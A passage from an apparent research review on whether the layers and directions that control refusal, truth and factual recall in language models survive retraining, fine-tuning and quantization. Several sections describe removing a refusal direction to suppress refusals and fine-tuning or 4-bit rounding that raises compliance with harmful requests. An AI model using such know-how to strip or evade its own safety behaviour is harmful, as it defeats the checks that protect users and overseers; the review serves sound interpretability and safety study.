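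They then set one model's refusal signal at layer 13, on each prompt, to the strength it had in a model from another run. Across 12 tests, this edit closed an average of 49% of the gap between the correlation of two separate runs and that of copies of one run. For example, if copies correlate at 0.98, raising the correlation between separate runs from 0.82 to 0.90 closes half the gap. Assigning the signals to the wrong prompts pushed the models further apart, and the same edit at layer 11 closed only 3% of the gap in the three tests that included it. So the layer that gives the best direction for suppressing refusal is not necessarily the one that best accounts for which prompts a run refuses.

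The importance of layer 13 doesn't fully carry over to smaller models. In the 300-million-parameter models, the correlation at layer 13 was 0.49. The 150-million-parameter models have only 12 layers, and the correlation reached 0.34 only at the last layer.

Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Chang and colleagues computed a direction for harmfulness in the same way, at the last token of the instruction. For 21 of the 25 data sets, the separate runs agreed almost perfectly on which prompts scored high. But in 71 of the 75 runs, the token that ended the instruction explained nearly all of the score. The runs had replicated a difference in how the example sentences ended, since 84% of the harmful examples used to find the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

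### Factual recall and toxicity

None of these experiments repeated causal tracing of facts or the search for toxic neurons across pretraining seeds, so they don't show whether a second run of GPT-2 XL would also recall facts around layer 15, or whether the leading toxic neuron of GPT-2 Medium would again be in layer 19. Fact recall is worth testing because the answers are often names, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs disagree most on rare tokens. The 410-million-parameter Pythia models, with ten public runs, are large enough for a first attempt. Repeating it at the sizes where most localization claims originate would take far more computing. Chang and colleagues cite ten 7-billion-parameter runs that each took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

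## Post-training and later fine-tuning

Separate pretraining runs end up with different coordinates, so a direction from one run has almost no effect in another. Post-training and fine-tuning start from existing weights, so a researcher can take a vector from the model before this training, apply it unchanged afterwards, and test separately whether the behaviour is still in the same layer and whether the vector still works.

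### Facts and truth before and after post-training

Du and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their finished assistants. They also included versions that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Their statements came in pairs with different subjects, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four labelled examples, the model had to answer TRUE or FALSE. They ran the false statement, patched in the true statement's vector at token $i$ and layer $l$, and recorded

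$$M_i^l=\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

If the patch makes TRUE four times as likely as FALSE, $M$ is log 4, or about 1.39. Averaging over all pairs gives a map with one cell for each layer and token. The high values were at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt.

Du and colleagues divided each map's range of values into 20 equal bins before comparing the maps. They set every cell in the lower ten bins to 0 and gave the upper ten the values 0.1 to 1. Across seven sets of statements, the base model's maps correlated with the assistant's at 0.98 or more in both families. They conclude that post-training hardly changes where a model stores facts.

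Setting the lower half to zero can inflate this correlation. In the following invented example, the two strongest cells rank the same in both models, and the other four rank in opposite order.

| Map | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, original values | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Assistant, original values | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
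| Either model after rescaling | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original values correlate at 0.75 and the rescaled ones at 1.00.

When a map is mostly zeros, a high correlation also shows mainly that the same cells pass the halfway mark in both models. Suppose 90 of 100 cells are zero in both models. The other ten take the values 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, twice each, and the second model has them in reverse order. The correlation over all 100 cells is still 0.93.

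Single cells did differ between the base Llama and its assistant, with the largest gap ranging from 0.2 to 0.5 depending on the statements. A gap of 0.5 is five bins, or about a quarter of the original range, and it could be larger if the rule had set one of the two cells to zero. The published figures don't show how high the correlation would be without the rule.

The correlation with the base model was −0.08 for the SFT version of Mistral on negated Spanish translations, so the measure can produce a low value. But the SFT version gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements, so patching could not locate anything. A more useful control would compare Llama with Mistral, since both have 32 layers and the city statements follow the same token pattern in both. Even unrelated models might produce similar maps, because information has to enter at the subject and reach the last token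 in any model that can do the task. Without that comparison, the evidence supports a stable rough profile but not a stable layer. Patching also tests only whether a state is sufficient for the answer and does not show which weights store the fact.

Du and colleagues also patched vectors from each model into the other. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but vectors from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They infer that the post-trained model still uses the old representations of facts and has also developed new ones that the base model cannot use.

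The truth direction changed less. Du and colleagues took it from layer 12 in every Llama version and layer 13 in Mistral. On six datasets, a probe built from the base Llama's direction classified the assistant's activations with an accuracy that differed by less than 4 percentage points from that of the assistant's own probe. Steering with the base model's direction moved the assistant's verdicts on statements about cities 90% of the way to the opposite extreme, compared with 88% for the assistant's own direction. Du and colleagues tested transfer only from the base model to the post-trained one. They suggest that truth probes also transfer the other way, which is probably true because the two directions are so similar. Because they used one layer per model family, their tests show that the direction survives at that layer, but not that the layer is still the best one.

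### The refusal direction changes, but its layer may not

The result for refusal was the opposite in two of three model families. Du and colleagues removed or added a refusal direction in each assistant and counted refusals.

| Share of prompts refused | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen1.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Harmful, assistant's own direction removed | 1% | 0% | 4% |
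| Harmful, base model's direction removed | 95% | 87% | 13% |
| Harmless, assistant's own direction added | 100% | 75% | 68% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 8% | 9% | 27% |

They conclude that a base model's refusal direction is of limited use after post-training. This holds for Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen, removing the base model's direction had 89% of the effect of removing the assistant's own direction. In the SFT version of Llama, adding the base direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, but removing it had no effect on the model's refusal of harmful ones.

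The best layer for finding the refusal direction stayed the same after post-training, even where the direction itself changed. Du and colleagues searched each version separately, and the search returned layer 11 for all three versions of Llama, layer 13 for both versions of Qwen and layer 23 for both versions of Gemma. In Llama, the best token position did change. But the evidence from the base Llama is weak, because removing its best direction lowered its refusals of harmful prompts only from 21% to 17%, so the search had little basis for choosing one layer over another.

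Truth and refusal probably differ because the model learns them at different stages. Facts such as Paris being in France help a model predict ordinary text, so it learns them in pre-training, and there is little need for post-training to rebuild that knowledge. Post-training adds most of the tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In a base model that seldom refuses, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests may reflect their subject matter more than any tendency to refuse.

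But Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that base models already refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both refused 3% of harmless ones. They concluded that in Qwen1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, chat training strengthens a mechanism the base model already has. A vector from the chat model could also induce or prevent refusal in the base model.

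These refusals could come from assistant conversations in the pretraining data, since little is known about what the Qwen and Gemma models were trained on. LLaMA 1 7B is a useful check because its training data predate ChatGPT, and in that model Kissane and colleagues found evidence against simple reinforcement of an existing mechanism. In the discussion below the post, one of them added that Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile, a public text collection, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a system prompt that described a helpful assistant, it refused all of them, though often for incompetent reasons. A base model can therefore produce refusals without safety training, but how often depends heavily on the data and the prompt.

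The two lines of evidence are consistent if post-training builds on a mechanism that the base model has but rarely activates. The chat model's direction would then work in the base model, as Kissane and colleagues found, but the base model's own direction could be too noisy to work in the chat model, as Du and colleagues found for Llama and Gemma.

### When the refusal direction appears

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested each released stage of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 16 layers. For each stage, Labunets computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer and removed it while the model responded to 60 harmful prompts. The base model refused little, and the removal made almost no difference. After SFT, the model refused nearly every prompt and had a direction that controlled refusal. Removing the direction had a clearly larger effect in the three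 later versions than in the SFT version. All three had also gone through DPO, and the last two had gone through reinforcement learning as well.

The directions from SFT onwards pointed almost the same way as the finished model's at every layer. In the finished model, the directions from layers 7 to 10 (relative depth 0.44 to 0.63) had the strongest effect. Labunets reports this ranking only for the finished model, so a change in the best layer between stages could have gone unnoticed. The released versions also differ in their data and training methods, and the comparison cannot isolate what any one stage contributed.

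Extra refusal training largely preserved the similarity between the directions for knowledge and safety refusals. The maximum similarity fell by at most 0.05 in the three assistants that Son and colleagues trained further. For toxicity, DPO likewise preserved the toxic neurons' value vectors, though it changed the neurons' activations.

An experiment with tiny transformers suggests why refusal might end up in layers that were already important. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models to copy either the first or last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout, while others saw mostly one task at first. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to refuse one task.

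In the models with equal training, both tasks depended on attention in the second layer. Disabling it cut accuracy to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In the models with unequal training, disabling it cut accuracy on first-symbol copying to 2% but left it at 99% on last-symbol copying, which relied mainly on the MLP. Patching then showed that refusal used the same components that had mattered before the fine-tuning, which were attention alone in the first group and both attention and the MLP in the second. The models whose tasks shared a component also began refusing the task they were supposed to keep. If large models behave similarly, the order of the pretraining data partly determines which components are later used for refusal. But the tasks are very simple, and only 22 of the 100 models with equal training learned them well enough to include.

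The last part of pretraining can also affect how much refusal later training removes. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining separate copies of one partly trained OLMo-2-1B. For the final 500 million tokens, they trained one copy on web text and another on safety text (harmful scenarios with critiques and revisions). After identical SFT, the two copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Identical DPO then reduced refusal by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic reduced it by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively.

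The gap shrank as the amount of safety text fell, from about 9 points when that text equalled 1% of the earlier pretraining to 3 points at 0.1% and half a point at 0.01%. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests. Lu and colleagues did not examine any layers, so the copies may or may not have held refusal in different places. But their result shows that equal refusal rates are not evidence that two models will respond alike to the next round of training.

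### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal too. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of what changes inside the model. It covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight assistants with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including one mixture-of-experts model. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data usually had this effect, while mathematics and medical questions mostly did not.

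They trained probes for harmfulness on each original assistant and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. The probes read two tokens, the last one of the request and the last formatting token before the answer. For each, they measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s},\qquad \text{retention}=\frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

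Here $\mu$ is the average score for each kind of request and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. If the averages are 4 standard deviations apart before fine-tuning and 2 afterwards, the retention is 0.5.

| Median retention | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Last token before the answer, probe for request length | 0.58 | 0.72 |

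Harm was still detectable at the end of the request, in every layer, even in models that complied with most harmful requests. At the token just before the answer, the scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, enough for a fixed threshold to start missing some. Within each of the eight assistants, every version with weakened refusal retained less of the gap between these scores than every version that had kept its refusal. The scores had also moved further for requests that a model complied with than for those it still refused.

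The last row is a control, because a request's length has nothing to do with harm. Its decline shows that fine-tuning disturbs the token before the answer in general, and that only part of the change is specific to harm. When Cao and colleagues retrained a probe on each fine-tuned model, it retained 0.67 at that token, so some of the loss occurs because information is still present but arranged differently. The result at the end of the request is also weaker on requests from other collections, where the models with weakened refusal retained 0.84, compared with 0.46 before the answer.

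This matters for claims about layers because the change does not happen at a single depth. The versions that lost refusal began to diverge from those that kept it at a relative depth between 0.30 and 0.69, depending on the assistant, and the loss was greatest in the last third of the network. Researchers can keep the same layer and probe to read harm at the end of the request, but the same layer now gives weaker evidence at the token before the answer. These results concern what a probe can read, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token.

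*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places the damage at the end of the network. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on small amounts of harmless data and estimated how sensitive refusal is to small changes in each layer's weights. After fine-tuning, the sensitivity of the last layer's MLP had risen 11.2-fold for refusal, compared with 1.2-fold for a science quiz. They then converted intermediate vectors directly into word scores. The scores of words that open a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of words that open a compliant answer rose more.

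Their causal test is much less informative than it appears, because it would succeed wherever the damage had occurred. Replacing the fine-tuned model's vector after the last layer with the original model's vector restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But only the conversion into word scores follows the last layer, so this patch copies almost the entire prediction from the original model. In five of the eight assistants that Cao and colleagues tested, the change was already visible halfway through the layers, which suggests that it begins before the last layer. The sensitivity measure is separate evidence, but it shows where further weight changes would affect refusal most, not where earlier changes caused the loss.

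Fine-tuning can also move the layer where researchers find the refusal direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining (2026)* reports shifts in both layer and token position. It compares several combinations of direction and layer for strengthening refusal in a medical version of Llama-2 7B, and uses the original model's direction at the fine-tuned model's layer. Du and colleagues saw the reverse in Llama and Gemma, where post-training changed the direction but not the layer. The choice of layer may be unstable simply because neighbouring layers can score almost equally well.

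When Lee and colleagues doubled the number of harmful training examples, the weight changes extended deeper into the network in all four models, but the average transition depth, the layer from which a clean state can restore refusal, did not change. The layers that training changes most are therefore a poor guide to the transition depth.

### Fine-tuning on reasoning

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 assistants on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and other reasoning. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20% of harmful requests, up from 10%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25%, up from 13%.

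To locate the change, they used centred kernel alignment to measure how much each layer's activations had changed on harmful prompts, and divided this by the change on harmless prompts. In the 7B model, the ratio peaked at 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 of 28. In the 3B model, it peaked in layers 20 to 26 of 36 and reached 2.27. The two bands are at similar relative depths, 0.54–0.68 and 0.56–0.72. However, the larger change on harmful prompts may not be related to safety, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and differ in other ways.

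Probes gave a clearer result. After fine-tuning, a probe for whether a request was harmful was still about 98% accurate in both models, but a probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Before fine-tuning, the refusal probe had beaten that baseline in the layers where the ratio peaked.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognize harm but no longer act on it. The finding that they still recognize harm agrees with the results of Cao and colleagues. The claim that they no longer act on it is less certain, because both models still declined to fulfil most harmful requests. The training examples contain long chains of reasoning, so the fine-tuned models may decide whether to refuse while they reason, and a probe on the prompt would miss that decision. The refusal probe also failed in every layer, so its failure does not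 single out layers 15 to 19.

The effect is not general either, since it did not appear, by the researchers' criterion, in a 14B Qwen2.5 model, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. Its location was not fixed even in the affected models. When Zhu and colleagues penalized movement along a safety direction in the layers they had identified, other layers sometimes moved instead.

### Which claims survive which training

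| Training | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training, facts (Du and colleagues) | Rough map of layers and tokens | New representations that the base model often cannot use |
| Post-training, truth (Du and colleagues) | Direction, at one tested layer | Little |
| Post-training, refusal (Du and colleagues) | Layer that gave the best direction | Direction, in Llama and Gemma |
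| Stages after SFT (Labunets) | Refusal direction | Strength of its effect |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (Cao and colleagues) | Harm readable at the end of the request | Separation just before the answer |
| Reasoning fine-tuning (Zhu and colleagues) | Harm readable | Refusal no longer predictable from the probed activations |
| Harmful fine-tuning (Lee and colleagues) | Average transition depth, as the number of examples grew | Depth of the weight changes |

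The ability to read a property from a model's activations survives further training best, but mainly for properties that are necessary for understanding text, such as truth and harm. After fine-tuning, it is harder to read whether the model will refuse, which is what someone checking a safeguard most needs to know. A developer who reuses a refusal direction after further training should test the vector and the layer separately, since either can change while the other still works.

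## Quantization

Unlike fine-tuning, which is meant to change a model's behaviour, quantization changes the weights only to save memory, and its users hope the behaviour stays the same. The compressed copy has the same layers in the same order, so researchers can compare it with the original layer by layer.

### Rounding a few weights to 4 bits

The simplest method replaces each weight with the nearest of $2^N$ evenly spaced values, where $N$ is the number of bits. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, give the rule for one row of weights, which amounts to

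$$\Delta=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N-1},\qquad z=\text{round}\left(-\frac{w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right),\qquad Q(w)=\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}+z\right)$$

The model stores the whole number $Q(w)$ and recovers the weight as $\Delta\,(Q(w)-z)$. In the invented example below, two rows of weights turn four input activations into the two numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream. The weights in each row range from −0.70 to 0.80, so the spacing $\Delta$ is 1.5/15 = 0.1 and $z$ is 7. The model stores the weight 0.23 as 9 and recovers it as 0.1 × (9 − 7) = 0.2.

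| Row | Weights | Output for input A (1, 1, 1, 2) | Output for input B (1, 1, 2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, original | −0.70, 0.80, 0.23, 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| First, 4-bit | −0.7, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.00 |
| Second, original | 0.80, −0.70, −0.08, 0.31 | 0.64 | −0.37 |
| Second, 4-bit | 0.8, −0.7, −0.1, 0.3 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

Suppose refusal varies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). For input A, the projection onto this direction is 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 1.262 before rounding and 1.260 after. For input B, it falls from −0.236 to −0.320, because the same rounding errors that almost cancel for A add up for B.

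Rounding leaves every weight in its place and close to its old value, so each position in the residual vector keeps its meaning. A researcher can therefore apply an old direction to the quantized copy without first fitting a rotation, which would be needed if the model were retrained from a new seed. Exceptions include QuaRot, which uses rotations to spread activation energy more evenly (Bhandari and Wade, *Steering Under Compression*, 2026). An old direction might then have to be rotated too.

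### The refusal direction before and after

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeated Arditi and colleagues' search on compressed copies of two models. Two of their compression methods, LLM.int8() and AWQ, are forms of quantization. The others prune the model by setting its less important weights to zero.

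| Model and compression | Best layer, original → compressed | Token position | Cosine similarity to the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, LLM.int8() | 14 → 14 | same | 0.996 |
| Llama-2 7B, AWQ | 14 → 14 | same | 0.996 |
| Llama-3 8B, LLM.int8() | 12 → 12 | same | 0.990 |
| Llama-3 8B, AWQ | 12 → 12 | same | 0.994 |
| Llama-2 7B, pruned in three ways | 14 → 14, 12, 12 | changed in all three | 0.54, 0.35, 0.34 |
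| Llama-3 8B, pruned in two ways | 12 → 12, 13 | same, changed | 0.90, 0.73 |

This is the most direct evidence that the location of refusal survives quantization, and the pruned copies show that the search can detect a change in location. The low similarities after pruning are less informative, because most of them compare directions from different tokens or layers, which could differ even within one intact model. All the methods halved the size of the models, which for quantization means 8 bits per weight, so the result does not cover the more common 4-bit copies.

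Chhabra and Khalili argue that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves their refusal direction. However, they do not report how often the quantized models answered harmful prompts. In one pruned copy of Llama-2, the best layer moved from 14 to 12, but the model answered 17% of plain harmful prompts, compared with 16% for the original. A change in the best layer therefore need not weaken refusal much.

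Even two estimates of the same direction differ if they come from different prompts. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculates how similar they should be when nothing has changed:

$$E[\cos]\approx\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts of each kind, which the researcher splits into halves, and $d$ is the length of the vector. $\rho$ is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, measured in standard deviations within each group. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, with $n=89$, $d=1536$ and $\rho=61.3$, the expected similarity is 0.982.

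Varshney objects that nobody can interpret the published similarity of 0.996 for Llama-2 without knowing $n$. But Chhabra and Khalili describe a training set of 128 prompts of each kind. If Llama-2 separates them as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B does, the formula gives 0.967 or 0.987, depending on how one adjusts for Llama's longer vectors. The published similarity is higher than both, so the objection is much weaker.

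Varshney's own measurements do show a small change at 4 bits. The refusal direction recomputed in a simulated 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B had a similarity of 0.965 to the original, an angle of about 15 degrees. The difference exceeds the noise, since directions computed from two halves of the prompts within the 4-bit copy had a similarity of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. At 8 bits, the similarity to the original was 0.9999. Varshney also reports that removing the refusal direction suppressed much of the refusal at every precision, but withholds the rates because nobody had checked the phrase-matching scorer against human labels.

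### Other directions

*One Vector or Many?* (2026) fitted steering against toxicity on full-precision models, and the steering still worked when applied to 8-bit copies and to copies in NF4, a 4-bit format. The confidence intervals allow for a loss of up to 14% of the toxicity that remains after ordinary difference-in-means steering. NF4 by itself raised average toxicity by 12% in a Granite model and 8% in a Gemma model, though the Gemma increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The copies' output was also slightly more repetitive, which may explain part of the increase.

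Bhandari and Wade extracted directions for sentiment and reasoning length from the original and quantized versions of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The similarity between the original and quantized directions was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4. They chose one layer near the middle of each model in advance, so they did not test whether quantization changed which layer was best. Quantization can also make a model less capable while leaving these directions similar. Without steering, the NF4 copy of Mistral-7B solved 36.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 54.5% for the original.

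*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) trained a probe at each layer of quantized models to separate true statements from false ones. Accuracy rose steeply up to the middle layers and stayed near 1.0 after that, even when the prompt told the model to lie. The original models separated the statements most clearly. These results don't identify a particular layer, because accuracy is flat across half the network. Training new probes on the quantized models also doesn't test whether a probe trained on the original model still works after quantization.

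### Refusal can change while its direction barely moves

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies and found shifts in opposite directions. Given the opening of a compliant reply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. On jailbreak prompts without such an opening, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, compared with 45.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

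Kaya tested whether any errors of that size would have the same effect by replacing the rounding errors with shuffled or random ones. Individual replacements moved the rates by up to several points, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift, and scaling them changed behaviour almost proportionally. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, as in the worked example.

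The real errors moved both models' activations along the refusal direction. The errors in other quantized copies did the same without changing behaviour, so a shift along this direction does not predict a change in refusal. Single answers are also poor evidence of damage, because even at 8 bits the automatic judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts while the overall rate showed no clear shift.

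Quantization can also compress the KV cache, which stores attention keys and values for earlier tokens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how far 3-bit rounding of this cache shifted activations along a refusal direction. The shift was 7.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.91 in Mistral-7B. Most of this gap reflects the total error, which was 131.7 in Qwen and 29.2 in Mistral. The measurements come from layers 0 and 3, where the damage was critical. These are far below the layers where Arditi and colleagues found their best directions, so a layer can be especially sensitive to rounding without being where refusal is determined.

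### Where factual recall weakens

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, tested factual recall in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B on 9,696 questions. They quantized the models with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes.

| Model | Full precision | bitsandbytes, 8 bits | bitsandbytes, 4 bits | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 70.3% | 70.6% |
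| Llama3-8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | 72.2% | 71.8% |

GPTQ gave similar results for the 7B Qwen model, but its 4-bit copy of the 14B model fell to 25.2%. The other 4-bit copies lost under 3 points, so such a large drop suggests a faulty copy more than a general effect of 4-bit rounding.

To locate the losses, Wang and colleagues scored each MLP neuron in the two smaller models by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer. They set a threshold at the lowest score among the top 300 neurons at full precision, then counted how many neurons in each layer of the quantized copies exceeded it. The counts fell most in the last layers. Total contributions fell most in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but in Llama3-8B they fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the final ones. The paper's summary, that quantization mainly affects the last layers, therefore fits Qwen better than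 Llama. Wang and colleagues suggest the difference may reflect how the two families store facts.

A drop in these counts does not mean recall has moved. Suppose two neurons in layer 20 have scores of 9 and 8, two in layer 27 have scores of 6 and 5, and the threshold is 5. If quantization lowers every score by 20%, the scores become 7.2 and 6.4 in layer 20 and 4.8 and 4.0 in layer 27. The count falls from two to zero in layer 27 and stays at two in layer 20, although all four scores fell by the same proportion and kept their order.

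If facts had moved between layers, there would be a loss in some layers and a matching gain in others. Qwen shows only the loss, so its facts seem to have weakened where they were. Llama shows both, but the gain could come from late layers compensating for the earlier damage. Patching the same facts in both versions would help separate these explanations. The neuron analysis covers only four kinds of fact, such as a person's mother or a landmark's continent, which Wang and colleagues chose because accuracy had dropped on them. It includes no facts that the models still recalled equally well, so it is unclear whether the late losses explain the errors or occur for every fact.

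A further test with two-step questions ("The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is") is harder to interpret. Llama3-8B answered 7.8% of the first steps correctly at full precision and 22.4% with AWQ. Rounding is unlikely to triple a model's knowledge, so the copies may have differed in something else, such as how they formatted answers.

### Dead, salient and redundant neurons

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, examined the first, middle and last layers of several models at 4, 8 and 16 bits. They found almost no change in the number of dead neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every input, although they had expected rounding to create more. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.4% of neurons were dead at both 16 and 4 bits.

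The number of salient neurons, those that most influence a prediction, changed more. In the first layer, it fell from 513 at 16 bits to 142 at 4 bits in Mistral-7B, but rose from 960 to 1,283 in Qwen-3B. The middle layer still had the most salient neurons and the last layer the fewest in all five models at all three precisions. Their rough distribution across layers therefore survived, although a shift to a neighbouring layer would have gone unnoticed. These counts come from one reading-comprehension dataset.

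Singh and Sajjad also expected quantization to increase redundancy, since rounding could make different neurons behave alike. They counted pairs of neurons with strongly correlated activations. Phi-2 had fewer such pairs after quantization, and the number in Llama-2-7B changed little.

### Layers that are sensitive to rounding

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, looked for the layers where disturbance weakens safety most. They changed one layer at a time and measured how much the loss $f$ on safety examples increased:

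$$S(\ell)=\big[f(\text{noise in layer }\ell)-f\big]+\lambda\big[f(\text{layer }\ell\text{ quantized})-f\big]$$

The factor $\lambda$ weights the quantization term. The highest-scoring layers were 24, 12, 31 and 29 in Llama-3-8B and 12, 19 and 11 in Qwen2-7B.

Layer 12 of Llama-3-8B is also where Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction, and it is the last of the published safety layers, 6 to 12. The other three layers lie far above that band. One layer falling in the band is weak evidence, because four layers chosen at random from 32 would include at least one from it about 65% of the time. In Qwen2-7B, the three layers lie at relative depths of 0.39 to 0.68, a range broad enough to overlap many published locations for refusal.

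Liu and colleagues tested the choice of layers by giving Llama-3-8B extra safety training and then refining only the selected layers for ten more steps. They compared this with refining layers chosen by two pruning scores, SNIP and WANDA, and with refining the whole model.

| Layers refined | Harmful answers, 4-bit weights | Harmful answers, 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 14.7% |
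| 24, 12, 31, 29 (sensitivity score) | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| 15, 16, 14, 13 (SNIP) | 11.3% | 16.7% |
| 31, 30, 29, 28 (WANDA) | 13.7% | 19.3% |
| All | 6.7% | 14.0% |

Refining the sensitive layers worked better than refining either of the other two selections. But with 4-bit weights alone, it was no better on this measure than refining nothing, and refining the whole model worked best. The WANDA selection did worst even though it shares layers 29 and 31 with the sensitive set. The results don't show that the four sensitive layers in particular determine how well refusal survives quantization.

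### Protecting the located weights

Task-circuit quantization turns a claim about location into a practical test. If a task depends on a small set of weights, storing those weights at 16 bits and rounding the rest to 2 or 3 should preserve much of the model's performance on it. Xiao and colleagues score every weight as

$$|W|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\right|\cdot|W_{\text{quantized}}-W|$$

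where $L$ is the loss on examples of the task. The first two factors estimate how much removing the weight would matter, and the third is its rounding error. The method protects the highest-scoring weights, usually about 0.35% of the total.

In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions was 66.5% at full precision. Rounding everything to 2 bits with GPTQ reduced it to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Protecting the selected weights raised it to 49.2%. At 3 bits, protecting them raised accuracy from 56.3% to 63.3%.

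The important control changes only how the protected weights are chosen. At 2 bits, protecting the largest weights gave 33.0%, and protecting those with the largest absolute gradients gave 42.7%. Leaving the rounding error out of the full score still gave 47.9%, so most of the benefit comes from identifying weights that matter rather than predicting which ones rounding will change most. These comparisons show that the choice of weights matters, though a random selection would be a useful further control.

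Which weights the method protects depends partly on the task. On humanities questions at 2 bits, accuracy was 48.0% when the method used humanities examples, 37.6% with science examples and 31.2% with Wikipedia text. The examples also guide how GPTQ rounds the unprotected weights, so the gap can't be attributed only to which weights were protected. These experiments support a claim about individual weights spread through the model. They do not test whether protecting a whole layer, such as one reported to be a refusal layer, would work as well.

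## Whether the located layer is a good place to intervene

Researchers who locate a behaviour in a layer often then edit, steer or freeze that layer. They assume that a layer where they can read the behaviour, or restore it with a patch, is also the best place to change or protect it. That assumption can fail even before anyone retrains or compresses the model.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

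Meng and colleagues introduced the editing method ROME together with causal tracing. ROME changes a fact by altering the MLP weights of one layer, which they chose by averaging tracing results over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing also predicts where an edit will work for each fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) could already complete. ROME and its successor MEMIT work well on layers 4 to 9 of this model, but for many facts the tracing effects were strongest in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

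For each fact, they edited nine layers in turn to make the model give a false answer, and scored each edit by

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer})-P_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1-P_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

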